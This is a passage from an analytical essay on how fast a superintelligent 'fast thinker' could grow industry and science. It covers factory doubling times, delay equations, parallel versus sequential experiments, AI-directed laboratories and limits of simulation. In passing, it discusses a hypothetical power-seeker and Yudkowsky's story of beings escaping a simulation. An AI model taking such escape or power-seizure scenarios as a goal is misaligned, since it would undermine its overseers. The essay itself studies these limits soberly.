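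Simple division slightly overstates the time because it ignores the output of the new equipment. If each new machine starts work immediately, the stock doubles in about 17 months. But the calculation also leaves out labor costs, which Forethought puts at very roughly half of the total. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh that omission, and better management by AI to speed up growth by another factor of two to four. It therefore estimates a doubling time of a year or less.

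The other method estimates how soon a robot earns back its price. Forethought multiplies an American manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year by six, because a robot can work day and night and AI would direct it with the skill of the best workers. A robot that costs about $100,000 would then earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, because doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks. Removing the cost of human planners and engineers shortens it to about a year.

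A similar calculation by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives returns of $250,000 a year and a payback time under six months. Binder, who assumes a much cheaper robot, gets six weeks. Payback times are an unreliable guide to growth because they are based on today's wages, which would fall once millions of robots competed for the same jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that growth could be faster than the payback time implies, because outside investors would invest heavily. The limit would then be how quickly factories could make robots.

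The estimates agree on about a year, but they are hardly independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison of capital and output, and gives the payback method less weight. The agreement mostly reflects the fact that American factories produce roughly their own value every year or two, which is true of ordinary industry regardless of any view about AI.

### What construction delays do to growth

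A short equation shows how building time affects growth. Suppose each unit of capital (factories, machines and robots together) produces *a* units of new capital per year, and each new unit takes a time *T* to build before it can start work. The units that start work today are those that industry began a time *T* ago, when it was smaller. If *K*(*t*) is the amount of capital at time *t*, it grows at the rate

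*K*′(*t*) = *a* × *K*(*t* − *T*)

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−*gT*) a time *T* ago. Dividing both sides by *K*(*t*) gives

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gT*)

With *a* = 1 and *T* = 1 year, *g* is 0.57 per year, and capital doubles every 14.7 months. If each unit of capital becomes ten times as productive, the doubling time falls to 4.8 months. Growth is then only about three times faster. The table gives doubling times for other values:

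| Building time | *a* = 1 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| 6 months | 11.8 months | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 1 year | 14.7 months | 4.8 months | 2.5 months |
| 2 years | 19.5 months | 7.5 months | 4.2 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats all capital as one product, ignores wear, and assumes that builders commit everything on the first day. In practice they commit it gradually, so *T* = 1 year is closer to a two-year construction project. Binder uses a similar toy model to explain why delays have little effect on his early estimates but matter more as growth gets faster.

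Unlike Amdahl's law, the equation sets no upper limit on growth. Industry can double every 4.8 months even though each factory takes a year to build, because builders keep starting new factories before the earlier ones are finished. But each further increase in productivity speeds up growth by less, while shortening the building time helps more. Halving it from a year to six months cuts the doubling time by about 20 percent at *a* = 1 and by about 40 percent at *a* = 100. A fast thinker that has already made its factories very productive should therefore focus on building them faster.

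### Could growth keep speeding up?

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before the cost halves. The figure is about 3 for the whole economy, 1 to 10 for chemicals, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. For robots, Forethought has just one estimate, from an investment firm that doesn't publish its raw data. Forethought settles on 1 to 5 doublings for robots and assumes that the growth rate doubles each time the cost halves.

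Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Industry would be 512 times its original size after five years and three months, compared with nine years at a constant rate.

The delay equation gives a reason to expect less. At a building time of one year, going from *a* = 1 to *a* = 2 raises growth by only about half. The growth rate doubles only if the building time halves as well. Learning curves measure cost, and cheaper factories don't necessarily get built faster. The famous building projects suggest that some could be, since ordinary schedules contain a lot of avoidable waiting, but cutting it can speed up construction only until none is left.

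Forethought looks at how fast living things multiply to find an upper limit on industry's growth rate. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to be a convincing model of machines that must eventually rebuild a modern economy. Fruit flies have brains and can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks in good conditions. MacAskill and Moorhouse also use the fruit fly, and argue that industry has an advantage over living things because it can commit large resources now to infrastructure that lets it replicate faster later.

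These animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but they are weaker evidence about industry, because a fly in a jar eats food that other organisms have made. Forethought's argument for the same speeds, based on learning curves, is shakier. It assumes robot production can grow a billionfold before sunlight becomes the limit, and gets a final doubling time of a few days in the cautious case, a few hours in the middle one and less than a second in the aggressive one, which is mainly evidence that learning curves shouldn't be extended that far.

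Some readers think all estimates based on present factories are much too slow for a superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* wrote that physics doesn't require a solar panel to take a year to produce the energy used to make it, and that the time could fall to a day or two. He pointed to duckweed, a plant that doubles about that quickly. Another reader told Binder that most industrial processes run faster on smaller machines, and that a workshop shrunk fivefold could double in about five weeks.

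Industry can't double faster than its power supply, and Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that today's solar power would be a tight limit. If the 2017 economy ran entirely on it, the maximum growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 per year, a doubling time of about 17 months. So he designs a solar panel for faster growth, a thin plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and that has to last only one year instead of 25. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power line, the system would take about ten days to produce as much energy as was used to make it.

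The factories that make the film and the cables need energy too, and shipping and processing take time. Binder estimates that such a power supply could double about every 16 days, counting the factories and the time to build them. His estimates range from about ten days to a month across several designs, with up to twelve days of transport at each link in the supply chain.

Parts of this system don't exist at scale. The panels use layered perovskite cells, which manufacturers have yet to mass-produce. The battery catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Binder's limit also covers only energy. When he makes energy free in his model of the present economy, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel become the next bottleneck. He thinks chips, vehicles and robots might be even harder to speed up,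 because their supply chains are much longer.

The critics are therefore probably right that a year isn't a physical minimum. Somebody still has to develop the faster technology, build the first factories with today's equipment and test them. A superintelligence could do the design work quickly, but its first expansion would start from existing factories, so Binder's estimates of several years for that phase are more relevant than the growth rate of duckweed.

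### What could keep growth slower?

Some work may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is Amdahl's law with a slow share of 5 percent. Reaching a factor of 20 takes a little over four doublings, and he expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. His argument depends on the freed workers being able to do those tasks. Cashiers can move boxes, but they would need years of training to repair a chipmaking machine.

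*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect that fewer and fewer tasks will need people. In that model, firms gather more data as they produce more, and the data lets them automate more tasks. Because of this continuing automation, growth becomes explosive even if labor and capital are poor substitutes at any given moment. Automation also advances within Jones and Tonetti's model, but at a pace based on American history, and their central forecast is modest growth. The disagreement is mainly about how soon machines will be able to do the last jobs. Binder more or less accepts this, writing that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen.

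Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases have little effect. Binder worries most about copper ore. Today's mines dig ore with about 0.5 percent copper. An economy ten times the size would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent, which takes roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per ton of copper. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would be thicker, and they would weigh half as much. Binder estimates that scarcer metals would slow growth by about 0.02 per year.

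But building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would be disastrous for the climate. Someone bent on seizing power might burn the coal anyway, but a builder who cares about the climate would have to switch to solar or nuclear energy, which at today's costs means a doubling time closer to two years than one.

Slow adoption of new technology would also cause delays. Binder considers a delay of a few years negligible, since nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That makes sense for predicting whether industry will eventually grow explosively, but less sense for estimating how much material power a fast thinker gains soon after it appears, because those few years are most of the period that matters.

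Some people who expect fast AI progress still reject these growth rates. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and a sharp acceleration in technology, but its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude lower than those of explosive-growth theorists.

People could also decide not to let it happen, but Binder thinks this would be hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China could soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to give them up, they would have to stop every other country from importing or developing the technology. This argument is weaker for the early years, when only a few countries would make the reducers, chips and machine tools that everyone else needs. Those countries could hold others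 back for a while by refusing to sell.

It is also unclear who would want so much output. One LessWrong reader asked Binder who is going to buy a car every other day, and another replied that there is no upper limit on what an arms race can cost. Consumers might well be satisfied long before industry had doubled ten times, but governments that fear each other might still want more. Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables can show how fast factories could multiply but not whether people will choose to allow it.

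## Can many experiments at once replace experiments in sequence?

Binder's growth rates are based on known methods. Developing faster ones requires experiments, and a fast thinker could try to save time by running many at once.

A round is a set of experiments that researchers design before they know any of the results, and then run at the same time. Because rounds happen one after another, running more experiments at once saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds.

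### A faulty part and a ten-dial lock

Suppose one of 1,024 parts is faulty, and a test on any group of parts shows whether the faulty one is among them. An engineer could test half of the parts, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, this takes ten tests. Each test depends on the result of the one before, so it also takes ten rounds.

The engineer can also run ten tests in a single round. To do this, the engineer numbers the parts from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number in binary, as ten digits that are each 0 or 1. Test 1 covers every part whose first digit is 1, test 2 covers every part whose second digit is 1, and so on. Each result gives one digit of the faulty part's number. If only tests 8 and 10 find a fault, the number is 0000000101, which is part 5.

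This shortcut depends on knowing that exactly one part is faulty. If parts 1 and 2 were both faulty, the results would be the same as if only part 3 were faulty. An engineer who tested one half at a time would still find one of the faulty parts.

Now consider a lock with ten dials, each with ten positions. A dial clicks when it reaches the right position, but only if all the dials before it are already right. With ten copies of the lock, an engineer can try every position of one dial in a single round, so ten rounds and 100 tests are enough. To open the lock in one round, the engineer would have to try all ten billion combinations. There are also options in between:

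| Dials solved per round | Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 2 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

Halving the time takes only five times as many tests in total. After that the total rises steeply, because each extra dial solved per round multiplies the tests per round by ten. With a thousand times as many copies of the lock, the engineer could solve four dials per round and finish in three rounds instead of ten.

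Amodei thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could work on them at the same time. That would produce more discoveries per year, but each discovery would still need its own sequence of experiments.

### When a few rounds are enough

Statisticians study the value of extra rounds with "bandit problems", named after slot machines. In these problems, someone repeatedly chooses between options whose average payoffs are unknown, and tries to keep the losses from bad choices as small as possible. In a medical version, doctors have two treatments and a fixed number of patients. The "regret" is the total benefit that patients lose compared with giving everyone the better treatment.

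In a fully adaptive trial, the doctors would wait for each patient's result before treating the next. In *Batched bandit problems*, Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) asked how much worse the doctors would do if they had to treat patients in a few large batches. In the policy the paper studied, the doctors give both treatments equally often within a batch and then compare results. Once one treatment is clearly better, every remaining patient gets it. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, the doctors choose the one with the higher average result so far.

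With *T* patients and *M* batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, this gives the following figures for 10,000 patients:

| Batches | Exponent of *T* | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| 10,000 (one patient each) | 1/2 | 100 |

Splitting a trial into five batches works almost as well as splitting it into 10,000, provided the first batches are small. With three batches, the doctors should compare results after a few hundred patients and again after about 2,000. If the batches were equal, a third of the patients would go through the trial before the doctors could compare any results.

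In simulations by Perchet and colleagues with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed results, their policy with five batches beat a standard adaptive method that used about 50. The adaptive method usually did better with other numbers of patients. But for a real study that measured outcomes six months after treatment, they calculated that their policy would need 1.5 years, while the adaptive method could need 56 batches and 28 years.

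*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) proves that a few rounds also suffice when there are more than two options. The number of rounds needed to match the best worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors, grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of patients. That double logarithm is less than 3 for a million patients.

Bandit problems suit parallel work because every option is available from the start. Rough first results are enough to show which options are worth testing further, and no result reveals an option that nobody had thought of. Choosing among 50 known alloys is a problem of this kind. Inventing a new alloy after seeing why those 50 cracked is more like the lock, because the next experiment depends on what the earlier ones showed.

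### When extra experiments barely help

Mathematicians have proved that some searches gain almost nothing from parallel work. In one such search, researchers want to minimize the cost of a process with *n* adjustable settings, such as temperatures and pressures. The cost forms a bowl-shaped surface over these settings, but researchers can only measure it at the settings they choose. In each round, they can take as many measurements as any fixed power of *n*.

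*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) proves that when *n* is very large compared with the number of rounds, *r*, the remaining error in the worst case shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*r*. Taking one measurement per round can achieve the same rate. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, with many measurements per round or just one. Arkadi Nemirovski had proved a similar result in 1994. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends such limits to a wider family of problems.

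The proof uses a surface that works much like the lock. Balkanski and Singer divide the settings into blocks, each with a hidden best combination. The measured result depends only on the block that currently contributes most to it, so the researchers almost certainly learn nothing about a later block until they have solved the earlier ones.

This is a worst case, and Balkanski and Singer list exceptions. With few settings, researchers can measure every combination. Two settings with 1,000 values each need a million measurements, which a large enough laboratory could take in one round. But 100 settings with only ten values each would need 10¹⁰⁰ measurements. Parallel work also helps when the quantity researchers are optimizing is a sum of many parts that they can measure separately. In some problems of choosing the best combination from a list, newer methods have reduced the number of rounds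 from roughly the length of the list to roughly its logarithm.

Nobody knows how much of industrial research resembles the worst case. Most real processes aren't designed to hide their later steps, so the theorem gives little reason for pessimism about a particular factory. But it rules out the general claim that enough parallel experiments can always replace sequential ones.

### Nelson's case for parallel attempts

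Researchers can also run several complete attempts at the same goal in parallel, in case some fail. If five independent attempts each have a 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. If each attempt takes a year, running them in parallel takes one year, while running them in sequence could take five.

The five attempts have to be independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they fail together, and the chance of success can stay close to 30 percent. Copies of one AI program might easily share such a mistake, so a million of them could provide fewer independent attempts than a few rival laboratories.

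The economist Richard Nelson made the classic argument for parallel development in 1961, using a fighter plane as his example. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through the numbers. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 percent chance that tests show the design to be a good one, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force can build several prototypes at once and finish the best. Scherer gives the results for one and two prototypes, and the other rows follow from the same assumptions:

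| Prototypes at once | Expected time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 months | $90 million |
| 2 | 50.8 months | $88 million |
| 3 | 46.5 months | $91 million |
| 5 | 42.3 months | $104 million |
| 10 | 40.2 months | $150 million |

A second prototype saves time and money because it makes an expensive failure less likely. But no number of prototypes can bring the total below 40 months, because building a prototype takes 20 months and finishing a good design, which has to come afterward, takes another 20.

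Scherer notes that Nelson left out a slower option. The air force could build one prototype, drop it if it turned out badly, and try another, up to three times. This would take 65.7 months on average but cost only $80 million. A buyer who badly wants the plane early should therefore run more attempts at once, while a buyer who can wait should run them in sequence.

In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5 percent chance of success, and the sponsor wants a 95 percent chance overall. The cheapest plan over six periods runs 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops as soon as one succeeds. The sponsor could instead start all 60 at once and finish in one period. Both plans assume that nothing can be learned from one project about the others. Scherer finds a stronger case for working in sequence when a failure shows how to do better next time.

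Nelson's earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), recommends parallel development mainly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project, which pursued several routes to bomb material, met the first two conditions but not the third, because its leaders built full-scale plants for routes that might have failed.

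### What limited AI-directed laboratories

Robots can now run experiments designed by an AI system. The largest example comes from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which published their results in early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds in six months, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. (OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* puts the number of mixtures at more than 36,000.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best previously published method.

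Each mixture needed about 20 hours to react, so six rounds required about five days of reaction time, under 3 percent of the six months. The paper doesn't fully account for the remaining time, but it describes several delays. The robots dispensed some liquids inaccurately, so staff had to test and change the stock solutions by hand. People bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had requested, though suppliers didn't sell most of the requested enzymes. The team also changed the DNA and improved the way it prepared the cell extract. A laboratory with better supplies and fewer faults could probably have finished the six rounds much sooner.

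Doing without the rounds would be harder. The early measurements varied by more than 40 percent between identical samples, and fixes brought the typical variation down to 17 percent. If the laboratory had run all 29,527 mixtures at the start, it would have used the inaccurate dispensing for all of them. GPT-5 also used results from earlier rounds in its later designs, though the experiment can't show how much this helped. Between the third and fourth rounds, people improved the ingredients and also gave GPT-5 internet access and a rival team's paper, so the jump in performance that followed has several possible causes.

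Better reasoning may reduce the number of rounds. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target color, one mixture at a time. It made 48 mixtures in each of six runs, about one every five minutes. A language model reached the target in fewer tries than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical method for choosing the next experiment. Mixing dyes is very easy, and the results can be measured quickly and accurately, so this is only weak evidence of what better reasoning could do in a difficult field.

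The hardware can also be unable to carry out the plan. According to R&D World, an AI system called AutoLabs was tested on five experiments using a laboratory robot. It wrote and successfully loaded the robot's instructions in every run of the first four, but the robot could fully carry out only two of the five. A wrong command can also damage equipment or waste scarce materials, which slows later experiments, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

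For that reason, laboratories still involve people. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent submit measurements and interpret the results within limits set by humans. They argue that a laboratory is autonomous only if people can trust the agent to run equipment unsupervised and to recognize when it needs help. Each time it asks for help, it has to wait for a person, who thinks more slowly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI systems can close parts of the experimental loop in particular laboratories, but that this isn't evidence that they can work unattended as general scientists.

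Reorganizing a laboratory can save a lot of time. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman describes a startup called Capable, which says it can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. He explains that the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. He argues from this case that AI isn't what produces the speed. But an AI planner could recommend the same changes, and the 24 hours cover only the first data, while some animal studies take months.

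### The A-Lab and the cost of unreliable results

The best-known robotic laboratory of the previous generation is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. In 2023 its builders reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version of their paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), gives the figure as 36 out of 57.

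The laboratory tested 353 recipes, or about 21 a day, using four furnaces. Of the 36 compounds, 30 came from recipes that software had proposed from earlier publications. With enough furnaces, the laboratory could in principle have tested those recipes in one round. But learning from results improved the recipes for nine targets, including six for which the initial recipes had produced nothing. Knowing which reactions had already occurred could also remove up to 80 percent of the possible recipes for a target.

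Slow reactions were involved in 11 of the A-Lab's 17 clear failures. The lab held its samples at high temperature for only four hours. When the researchers reground some of the failed powders by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more compounds. More furnaces would have allowed more attempts, but some reactions may have needed more time.

Outside chemists questioned whether the laboratory had identified its products correctly and whether they were new. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied with more data in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he conceded that a human could analyze the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later acknowledged the concerns in *Author Correction*. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

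The dispute matters for speed because researchers use earlier results to design later rounds. If a laboratory wrongly concludes that it has solved the third dial of a lock, all its work on the fourth is wasted. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* makes the more general point that speed isn't the same as reliability. Checking results takes time, though much of the checking is analysis, which a fast and careful thinker could speed up.

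### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. It finished in 2003. The machines of the time could read only a few hundred letters at once, but laboratories in six countries could divide up the work because reading one piece of DNA didn't depend on having read another.

Even so, the project spent much of its first decade on preparation. Researchers mapped where each piece belonged, practiced on simpler organisms and developed cheaper methods. Full-scale sequencing of human DNA began only in 1999. The laboratories then took about 15 months to produce most of the draft they announced in June 2000.

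Celera, a private competitor founded in 1998, showed that computation could replace part of the preparation. It broke up the whole genome at random, read the fragments and used computers to work out how they fitted together, which let it skip much of the mapping that the public project had done first. It also used the public project's data, so its speed wasn't entirely its own achievement.

About 8 percent of the human genome remained unfinished until 2022. Much of that part consists of long, repetitive stretches. The old machines could read only short fragments, which look alike in such stretches, so using more of those machines wouldn't have solved the problem. Researchers needed instruments that could read far longer pieces, and someone had to develop those first.

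### COVID-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days. It could work that quickly because scientists had spent years studying related viruses and developing the messenger-RNA technology behind the vaccine. The first volunteer got a dose on March 16. Britain authorized the first vaccine of this type, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on December 2. Even an instant design would have saved only a few days out of nearly eleven months.

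Developers saved time by overlapping steps that normally follow one another. They combined phases of the trials and prepared later phases while earlier ones were still running. Regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Companies and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They also made several attempts at once, as Nelson had recommended. BioNTech tested four candidates in people before choosing one for the main trial, and the American government backed six vaccines of three different types.

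Researchers still had to wait for people to catch COVID-19 in the course of ordinary life. In Pfizer's main trial, which began in late July 2020, each participant got two doses, three weeks apart, of either the vaccine or a placebo. By mid-November, the researchers had counted 170 cases among more than 43,000 participants, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of about 95 percent.

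More participants can shorten this wait. Suppose 20,000 people get the placebo and 0.4 percent of them fall ill each month. That gives 80 cases a month, so the trial needs about two months to reach 160. With 40,000 people on the placebo, it would need one month. But doubling the trial doesn't shorten the three weeks between doses, the time the body takes to develop immunity, or the median of two months of safety follow-up that American regulators wanted after the second dose.

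Amodei writes that regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months and arguably should have done so in about two. Two months would have been very tight for the trials as designed. Pfizer started counting cases for its main result four weeks after the first dose, and Moderna started after six. That would have left only two to four weeks for infections to build up, and no time for earlier trials to find a dose. Two months might have been possible if regulators had accepted weaker evidence or if researchers had deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers. Deliberate infection would have removed the wait for natural infections, but it raises ethical problems and would still have left rare side effects unknown.

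### Parallel laboratories take time to build

Running more experiments at once requires more laboratories, with instruments, materials, electricity and people or robots to load the samples. A thousand robotic laboratories ordering the same enzyme would join the same queue, and thousands of prototype aircraft would need thousands of engines.

Suppose a team working on the ten-dial lock can run ten tests a month. It decides to build ten times as much laboratory space, which takes six months. Meanwhile it solves six dials in the existing laboratory. It then solves the other four at two a month and finishes after eight months instead of ten. If the new laboratories took a year to build, they would open too late to help with this lock, but they would still halve the time for the next one.

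## Can simulation and better reasoning replace experiments?

A fast thinker that doesn't want to wait for more laboratories could try to manage with fewer experiments. Existing data might already contain the answer, or a computer might simulate an experiment faster than anyone could run it.

Kevin Kelly thinks neither simulation nor better reasoning can go far in replacing experiments. In *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium, he writes that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading the scientific literature and thinking about it, or study past nuclear experiments and have a working fusion reactor a day later. He accepts that people will simulate cells and atoms, but they will have to check those simulations against real cells and atoms, which faster thinking does not speed up. He still expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly.

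*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives examples of inventions that came long after people had what they needed to make them. The Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first famous flight was in 1783. These cases show that people can overlook an answer for centuries. They are weaker evidence about ageing, because nobody knows whether biologists already have the data they need.

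### Faster tests and devices that work either way

The book website If Anyone Builds It lists several ways to avoid waiting for experiments. One is to think harder to find a faster test that is about as reliable. American weapons scientists did this when they wanted to know whether the plutonium in old warheads would deteriorate over a century or so. Radioactive decay damages the metal from within, so they mixed in a form of plutonium that decays much faster. Their samples aged about 16 times as fast as normal, and by 2012 some had reached the equivalent of 150 years without any unexpected problems.

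This shortcut worked because the scientists already knew what causes the damage. Nobody can make a person age 16 times faster in the same way, since biologists don't know all the causes of ageing or how they interact.

Another option is to build something that works whichever theory is right. The website's example is GPS. Relativity predicts that clocks on its satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day. In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite with a clock correction they could switch on from the ground. They left the correction off for about 20 days, found that the clock was fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and then switched the correction on.

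Covering one uncertainty like this is easy, but ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties have 1,024 combinations, and a device that works under all of them may be impossible to build. A generous safety margin can still sometimes cover a problem that nobody thought of, as the spare fuel channels at Hanford did.

### What Einstein knew and what he didn't

The website's boldest claim is that a good enough thinker often needs no new test. Its main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers first tested one of the theory's new predictions during the solar eclipse of May 1919, when they measured how much the sun bends starlight. The website says that this took eight years but didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit and was clearly correct.

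Einstein finished general relativity in November 1915, so the wait for a test was under four years. It was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he published an earlier prediction of how much the sun bends light. That prediction was about half the correct value. War and clouds prevented astronomers from testing it during an eclipse in 1914, and Einstein corrected it through reasoning alone when he completed the theory. But one of the best physicists in history had the wrong value for four years, and a successful measurement would have exposed the error.

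Einstein also had excellent data. Experiments had shown to about one part in 100 million that different materials fall at the same rate. Astronomers had followed Mercury for two centuries and found that its orbit turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gave the right figure without any adjustment, which is strong evidence even though the measurement came before the theory. The website's claim that scientists tend to undervalue such evidence has merit. They do so partly because people can adjust a theory to fit results they already know, but Einstein's theory left no room for that.

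Other questions stayed open after 1915. The equations allow an extra term, the cosmological constant, which affects how the universe expands, but they don't determine its size. Einstein added it in 1917 to keep his model of the universe from expanding or collapsing, before astronomers found that the universe is expanding. Astronomers first found in 1998, by measuring distant exploding stars, that the term, or something that acts like it, isn't zero.

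The website adds that a competent civilization could have tested general relativity sooner, for instance by putting clocks on satellites. That test would have taken less than a day for people who already had rockets, but in 1915 the fastest test depended on equipment that would take decades to develop.

### Could a superintelligence learn physics from a falling apple?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book, had made a stronger claim about data in May 2008. His short story *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second. The first picture takes six weeks to arrive and contains about 4.2 million bits. The next comes ten years later. By the third picture, physicists have a decent theory of the alien world it shows. They eventually learn that they live in a simulation run by slow and rather dim aliens, and break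 out of it. This takes them half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his data. He writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that, on average, one bit of data can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Picking out one of a million equally likely theories therefore takes at least 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, which is plenty, but he also grants that a bit gives no information about a quantity it has no connection to.

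titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, argues that webcam frames have almost no connection to the law of gravity. Two apples in the same picture fall side by side and don't visibly attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a meter apart, their gravity pulls each of them about a billionth of a meter in ten seconds, and any breeze moves them much farther. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) To measure this kind of attraction, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with balls of about 160 kilograms and shield it from drafts. titotal also shows the reader a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics and that the software behind them contains no law of gravity.

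titotal points out that the apples would fall in the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. This actually helps Yudkowsky a little, since Einstein started from the same observation, and a superintelligence might too. But thinking of a theory is much easier than finding out that it is true, and three frames can't show whether the camera is on a planet or in a spaceship. titotal treats Yudkowsky's claim as a statement about which theories would be likely, which is stronger than what he wrote. On what an AI could actually do with its conclusions, titotal has the better argument.

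A real AI system could read the known laws of physics in a textbook. Even the people in the story learn a lot by reading the aliens' physics papers, which report the aliens' own experiments.

### When simulation works

Simulation lets a fast thinker use known laws to predict what an experiment would show. It needs laws that cover the process, a calculation small enough for computers to run, and data about the real system, both to set up the simulation and to check it.

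Physicists have known the basic equation for electrons in atoms since 1926, but the calculations chemists need are often too large to carry out. One unit of table salt, a sodium atom and a chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. To describe all their joint positions on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and test their accuracy against measurements.

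A simulation may also lack data about the particular object it models. Tiny amounts of impurities change how well silicon conducts electricity. No one can calculate from equations alone which impurities a given block contains, so someone has to measure them.

### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics simulates how atoms move by calculating the force on every atom, moving each one a tiny distance, and repeating. For proteins, each step usually covers about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, because longer steps would miss the fastest vibrations. Simulating one microsecond of protein motion therefore takes about 500 million steps, and many proteins take milliseconds or longer to fold.

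Each step starts from the positions that the last one produced, so the steps have to run one after another, which limits how fast a simulation can finish. More processors can share the work within a step, but only until the time they spend communicating outweighs the gain. According to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023), the first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and it took another 21 years to reach a microsecond. Progress on duration then stalled in the mid-2000s, according to *Breaking the mold* (2024). Computers kept gaining processors, which let researchers simulate more atoms but not proportionally longer periods.

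Special hardware has since made these simulations faster. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a machine built only for this purpose, which can simulate 100 microseconds of a million atoms' motion in a day. Real atoms move about 860 million times faster. PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation* offers American researchers time on a smaller version, which was due to start running in April 2025.

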